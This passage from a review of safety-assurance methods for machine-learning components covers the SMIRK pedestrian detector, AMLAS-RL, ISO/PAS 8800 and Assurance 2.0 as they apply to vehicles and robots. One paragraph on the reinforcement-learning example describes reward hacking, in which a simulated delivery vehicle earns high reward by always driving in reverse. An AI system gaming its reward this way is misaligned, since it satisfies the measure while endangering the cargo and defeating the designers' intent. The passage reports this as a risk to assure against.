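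Both scenarios count as passes because the system requirement is for SMIRK to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, not to stop the car in time. When a collision is unavoidable, braking is meant to reduce the speed of impact. The test is fair to the ML component, which added no delay. Whether the car has enough room to stop belongs in the system's safety case.

The second collision is still odd. The car and the pedestrian were about a second apart, and in the first collision the brakes cut the car's speed by 8 metres per second in no more than 15 metres. Borg and colleagues note that the car barely slowed in the second collision but do not explain why.

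These tests could easily have missed the problem with the construction worker. He appears in four of the 25 scenarios, three of which start within 50 metres. If SMIRK misses him in 8.8% of images at that range, it would still detect him on the first frame of all three scenarios about 76% of the time.

### Where the thresholds came from

Most of SMIRK's numerical limits come from earlier publications. The 93% accuracy target, for example, comes from an illustrative figure in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked that the target was feasible for SMIRK and later cited the system tests as support. The feasibility check doesn't show that a detector that meets the target is safe enough.

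The team's accuracy measure adds to the difficulty because it divides correct detections by all images, including those with no pedestrian. A perfect detector would therefore score only 96.3% within 80 metres, so SMIRK's 94.4% means it found about 98% of the pedestrians in that range. Adding more images with no pedestrian would lower the score without making the detector worse.

The limits for misses and false positives follow an earlier paper by Henriksson and others on evaluating monitors for neural networks. The four-second threshold is better supported, because the team took it from an existing braking system design and then checked it by calculating braking distances at different speeds. None of the other limits has a comparable link to what happens on the road, and the safety case does not relate a 7% miss rate to a number of collisions.

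The paper gives two different limits for the share of frame sequences that may fail. Under the requirement, SMIRK must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame out of five in 99% of sequences, so at most 1% may fail. The limit in the results is 3%. SMIRK failed in 2.3% of sequences, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. The journal version has the same discrepancy. The detector alone failed in 0.13% of sequences and would have met both limits, so adding OOD detection caused SMIRK to miss its own requirement.

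The 2.3% also shows that the misses cluster. SMIRK missed the pedestrian in about 2% of the images that showed one within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, only about 0.4% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more. SMIRK's design makes clustering more dangerous, because once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it whatever later frames show. A wrong rejection in one frame can therefore prevent the car from braking for that person at all, and a limit on the share of missed frames does not control how often this happens.

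### Lessons and limits

A simulator provides cheap data with perfect labels, but it contains only what someone puts in it. Borg and colleagues found this especially limiting for negative examples, the images that teach a detector what is not a pedestrian. Real roads have many signs, trees and animals, while SMIRK's simulated road had only the shapes that the team added. The detector could not tell these shapes from people until the team included some cylinders in the training data. Borg and colleagues leave open how to specify negative examples for synthetic data.

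The partners also spent a long time agreeing on what the detection metrics meant. Newcomers were baffled that a result counts as a false positive if the detector finds a person but draws the box badly. Braking for that person would be correct, so a false positive in the model's test results does not necessarily mean ghost braking. The team kept the two terms distinct and recommends internal training on them.

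The choice of score for comparing trained models is a safety decision that is easy to overlook. By default, YOLOv5 ranks models by a score that gives 90% of the weight to an average over increasingly strict overlap thresholds, which favours precisely drawn boxes. The SMIRK team used only the score at 50% overlap because it was easier to explain to an assessor. The team could have added a term for fairness between groups but preferred to keep the measure simple.

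Borg and colleagues acknowledge limits in their evidence. They expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to real cars but think the work on data and deployment would change most. In their earlier research, nearly identical tests had given considerably different results in different simulators. They gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape the same simple one, and they accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the system tests. The industrial partners were concerned about liability and reluctant to attach their names to anything that might imply responsibility, so the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. The finished safety case was large even though it covered only one pedestrian on an empty road.

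### Uses in other industries

The evidence from other reported uses of AMLAS varies in strength. Paterson and colleagues cite one more application of the full method, to a wildfire alert system, with a complete argument about missed fires and false alarms. Hawkins, one of AMLAS's creators, led that work, so unlike SMIRK it is not independent. In healthcare, they cite a published study of the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, and describe an application to a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis and is already in clinical use. Deployment of the prostate cancer system exposed a hazard that the original analysis had missed, in which the system recognised a cancer correctly but marked too little of the tissue. York's researchers also state that AMLAS has supported guidance in defence, healthcare and the car industry. One such document, *Healthcare supplementary guidance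 for Assurance of Machine Learning*, lists points for healthcare teams to consider when applying the method. It shows that a health service took an interest in AMLAS, but it contains no safety case for a particular product. Paterson and colleagues are still running case studies on how effectively AMLAS produces a clear safety case.

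## Later frameworks: reinforcement learning, ISO/PAS 8800 and assurance in operation

SMIRK's developers could divide their images into three sets because the images existed before training began. A reinforcement learning agent has no such collection. It acts in an environment, receives a reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Its actions affect what it observes next, so its data changes as it learns. For instance, a vehicle that has learned to keep away from obstacles gathers few further examples of being close to one.

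In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning. AMLAS-RL keeps the six stages but replaces the three data sets with three plans.

### Plans in place of data sets

The training plan [N] specifies the simulator, how each practice run starts and ends, and what the developers record. The internal test plan [O] describes how they will evaluate the result. An independent team writes the verification plan [P], which the developers do not see while they build the system.

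The four data requirements now apply to whatever generates the agent's experience. Accuracy means that the simulator reproduces real dynamics, relevance means that its simulated sensors resemble the real ones, and completeness means that it covers the operating environment. Balance depends on the training plan, which must make the agent explore widely and revisit situations where necessary. The reward also influences which situations the agent encounters, but the developers do not design it until Stage 4, so they cannot fully justify the data in Stage 3. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap between the stages to future work.

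Their example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. The layout is random and includes one obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could damage the cargo. The vehicle has three safety requirements:

- It reaches the goal with energy left with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. (The published wording is ambiguous, but this is how the team tests it.)

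For the pedestrian detector, the hardest step was translating requirements on the car into measures of the model. Here the learned controller drives the whole vehicle, so the team can test the original requirements directly. The difficulty is now in designing the reward. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to the goal, loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and loses 10 for a collision. None of these terms represents the 20-step limit, so a high reward does not show that the vehicle stays within it. An agent can also earn a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted, which is called reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to always drive in reverse, which could endanger the cargo.

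The team trained the controller with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG). One network sets the wheel speeds from 48 distance readings, and another estimates how much reward those speeds will eventually bring. The team planned to start with 500 practice runs. Each could last up to 500 steps, twice as long as the energy supply would allow, to give the agent time to explore.

The verifiers ran 500 missions with random layouts and another 250 in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. They used 5,000 further runs to estimate a Markov model, a table of the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next. The program PRISM then used this model to calculate how often missions would succeed or fail.

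| Measure | Limit | Developers' test | Random layouts | Starts near obstacle | Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal with energy left | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions that end in a collision | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle fails verification because it does not meet the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to Stage 3 to reconsider all three plans. The separate verification plan was useful because it revealed a problem that the developers' own test, with 1,000 random layouts, had not shown.

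The passing results also don't firmly establish that the requirements are met. With the 99% sampling margin used earlier for the pedestrian detector, a success rate of 60.8% over 500 missions is uncertain by 5.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be about 55%. Even 5,000 runs leave a margin of 1.8 points, too wide to establish that the rate is above 60%. The figures for unsafe zones are averages, so many missions could exceed 20 steps even with an average of 15.5.

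Another weakness is that the published results do not show where or why the vehicle failed in the missions that neither succeeded nor ended in a collision, which made up about 32% of the developers' test. The vehicle must have run out of energy in all of them. Successful missions finished with an average of 161 of the original 250 units of energy left, so in these missions the vehicle probably got stuck.

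PRISM's calculation is exact for the Markov model, but the model is a simplification. It records the vehicle's energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones, but not its direction, so it can't distinguish driving towards the obstacle from driving away from it. The formulas in the paper also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As written, the first formula requires at least 60% of missions to end in a collision. The results are labelled correctly, so this is probably an error in the text, but it shows why a team should review formal requirements as carefully as those in plain English.

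A simulated example cannot test the step that matters most for a physical vehicle, which is measuring how far the simulator departs from reality and showing that the controller tolerates the difference. Imrie and colleagues can assume a perfect simulator because their vehicle and its surroundings exist only in simulation. The failed vehicle also never went through Stage 6, deployment. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the task with a physical robot. They cite an earlier safety case for a small physical car, the Quanser QCar, but its developers applied only three stages of AMLAS, and only after they had built the learned component.

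### ISO/PAS 8800 and the battery gauge

ISO/PAS 8800 addresses how the argument for a learned component in a road vehicle fits with the standards a carmaker already follows. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), Skoglund, Warg and colleagues at RISE, the institute that maintains SMIRK's code, apply it to a neural network that estimates how much charge remains in a car's battery.

The specification divides an AI system into components, some of them trained models and others ordinary code that prepares the inputs or processes the outputs. ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function as a whole and all the ordinary code, including code inside the AI system. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the models and the AI system that contains them. SOTIF also applies if the function depends on complex sensors such as cameras or radar. The battery estimator therefore falls under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS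 8800, while a pedestrian detector falls under all three.

A low rating under ISO 26262 does not remove the need for SOTIF analysis or ISO/PAS 8800. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, consider a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In their hazard analysis, they assigned it no ASIL, partly because the driver remains responsible. In their SOTIF analysis, they still identified a hazard, because the car could mistake a similar road nearby for the motorway and offer hands-off driving there. Since a learned component could cause that mistake, they conclude that ISO/PAS 8800 applies.

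The ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle begins when the vehicle's engineers assign safety requirements to the AI system. The AI team refines these, specifies and collects the data, trains the model, tests it, and then validates it as part of the larger system. When a test fails, the team looks for the cause in the requirements, the data or the model. If the AI system still cannot meet a requirement, the vehicle's engineers may have to change the design around it, for instance by restricting the operating conditions or adding a different sensor. Monitoring continues after release, and Abbaspour and colleagues note that any modified AI system must be approved again before it returns to the road.

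#### Faults in the battery estimator

If the car underestimates its charge, it may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the cabin. Skoglund and colleagues propose a safety cage, a simple conventional monitor that blocks the network's estimate when voltage and temperature indicate danger. The cage also makes it easy to divide the system between the two documents, with the monitor under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. But the network still needs its own safety requirements unless the monitor can catch every dangerous failure.

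For the experiment, they used a network that other researchers had trained to estimate a battery's charge from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. They simulated a permanent fault by fixing one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for an entire discharge of the battery. They tested both values for 62 of the 64 bits in each of the three inputs, which makes 372 faults. They then compared the network's estimates with its estimates from the undamaged data.

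Some of the faults caused large errors. Faults in the voltage readings had the greatest effect, followed by current and then temperature. The size of the change in the data was a poor predictor of the effect on the estimate. When bits stuck at 0, temperature readings changed the most but affected the network the least. One voltage fault had an effect only below about 44% charge. Above that level, the bit already had the value at which it was stuck, so a test on a nearly full battery would have missed the fault.

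These results show why the network needs protection, but not whether the safety cage provides it, because Skoglund and colleagues leave testing the monitor to future work. If the monitor and the network share a voltage sensor, the faults that disturb the network most would also reach the monitor. The data covers only discharging, although the worst hazard arises during charging. The published error measures also ignore direction, so a reader cannot tell which faults led to underestimates, the dangerous kind of error, and which led to overestimates. The study usefully maps responsibilities and includes one robustness test, but it falls some way short of a complete safety case under ISO/PAS 8800.

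#### Similarities to AMLAS

ISO's August 2024 draft, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has much in common with AMLAS. Both start from requirements on the larger system and treat data as a subject for safety engineering in its own right. An annex to the draft contains an argument pattern for supervised learning with assurance claim points, which AMLAS also uses to attach arguments about trust in the evidence. The draft goes further than AMLAS in other areas, with separate clauses on safety analysis, confidence in development tools and measures during operation. AMLAS, however, provides a pattern for every stage and is not confined to vehicles.

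The resemblance does not establish that one document influenced the other. Burton, Gauerhof and others had already applied assurance claim points to pedestrian recognition in 2019, before either document appeared. AMLAS does not appear in the draft's table of contents. The York Centre for Assuring Autonomy's web page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* refers to "new standards" that cite the method but does not name them.

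*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates that a team can test. According to the paper, this has not been done for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver takes over on request. AMLAS makes the same assumption about its allocated requirements (A1.1).

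#### Objectives without a method

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for stating what developers must achieve but not how to verify, quantify and trace it. Colin Paterson is also the lead author of the 2025 journal version of AMLAS. The paper proposes a partial solution in which one language model generates rare driving or robot scenarios, a second critiques them, and a simulator runs the improved versions to expose weaknesses.

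The draft has sections on designing thresholds and on methods for testing AI components, but the worked example by Abbaspour and colleagues shows how much developers still have to decide. The component that recognises the motorway must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also produce a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, the first limit allows 1,800 errors and the second allows one. The example is only a proof of concept, but a real team would have to decide what counts as an error before it could test the component.

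They also suggest comparing the measured risk with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres. Even with no such events, a team would need about three million representative kilometres to support that target with 95% confidence. AMLAS does not solve this problem either, since it does not explain its accuracy figure of 0.93.

Language models in vehicles widen the gap. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a GSN argument about a language model that could delay steering and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and SOTIF incomplete. It also notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match human intentions.

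### Defeaters and changes after deployment

An unchanged safety case can become wrong when operating conditions change, for example when road workers start to wear a new kind of jacket. Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is meant to make such weaknesses easier to find. It organises a case into claims, arguments and evidence, and adds defeaters, which are explicit reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. The team must refute each defeater or accept it openly as a remaining risk.

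For SMIRK, for example, a reviewer could have written a defeater against the claim that the system misses few pedestrians: "The OOD check rejects people whose clothes differ from those in the training data." To answer it, the team would have had to look at the results for the construction worker separately, and those results would have supported the objection.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) extends Assurance 2.0 to the whole life of a vehicle. The team comes from the University of Warwick and Wayve, a British company whose AV2.0 system drives with a single neural network. Their framework divides the argument into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, and then into 15 smaller stages. For each stage, it covers the people, tools, methods, materials and organisational environment, and how the team measures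 each one. This produces at least 150 parts, which the researchers record in spreadsheets.

Four of the 15 stages come after deployment. If a car in service nearly hits a road worker, the company records the event through operational monitoring and looks for the cause through incident analysis. During change management, it assesses possible corrections, retests the revised system and updates the safety case. It then sends the new software to the fleet and continues monitoring. The results can also lead it to change the original requirements and test scenarios.

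The published example demonstrates less than this. Chen and colleagues filled in parts of the case for AV2.0, but the tables they print contain no defeaters, and the template has no column for them. The evidence for the testers consists of résumés and qualification checks, and the evidence for operational monitoring consists of documented techniques and audit reports. An audit can confirm that a company has a procedure for investigating near misses, but it doesn't show that the procedure finds the right causes or that the cars are safe.

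#### Whether AMLAS stops at deployment

Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS as mainly a method for assurance during development. They acknowledge that it supports monitoring after deployment, but argue that it doesn't fully address systems that learn or adapt in use.

AMLAS does require monitoring in use, such as the check for fading daylight, but such a check protects the car only from dangers the team has foreseen. To find out whether the safety argument itself is wrong, somebody has to collect evidence from the road and compare it with the argument's claims. The 2025 pattern still has no evidence under its claim about managing violated assumptions (G6.4), so the criticism is largely fair on this point.

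Their complaint about the lack of tools is less persuasive. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy offers a prototype from May 2022 that guides users through AMLAS and generates the safety case. Chen and colleagues have spreadsheets but leave the program for turning them into diagrams to future work. Their example also does not show how to assure a vehicle that keeps learning on the road. ISO's draft covers operational evidence more explicitly than AMLAS does, with sections on collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and retraining and reapproving the system.

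AMLAS's gap is common. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% connect safety claims to operational monitoring and decisions about the system. By its classification, 42 studies explicitly use test results and similar observations as evidence, and 17 use data from operation.

Their categories also help distinguish the three frameworks. AMLAS and AMLAS-RL mostly use constrained claims, which hold only within a defined operating context, and support them with tests. The battery monitor belongs to a barrier argument, in which one safeguard limits the harm when another part fails. Assurance 2.0 encourages people to look for objections, but the example from Wayve relies mainly on conformity with standards and good practice. That kind of argument is easier to audit but provides only indirect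 evidence of how the car behaves.

Lee and colleagues want every safety case to specify the changes that would require revalidation. They also describe earlier work that links claims to live measurements in service, so that worsening results cast doubt on the claims. For a pedestrian detector, the triggers for revalidation could include a new camera, a retrained model or repeated misses of people in similar clothing. AMLAS already includes a log of erroneous behaviour, which would record such misses, but it doesn't specify how many should prompt a review of the safety argument.
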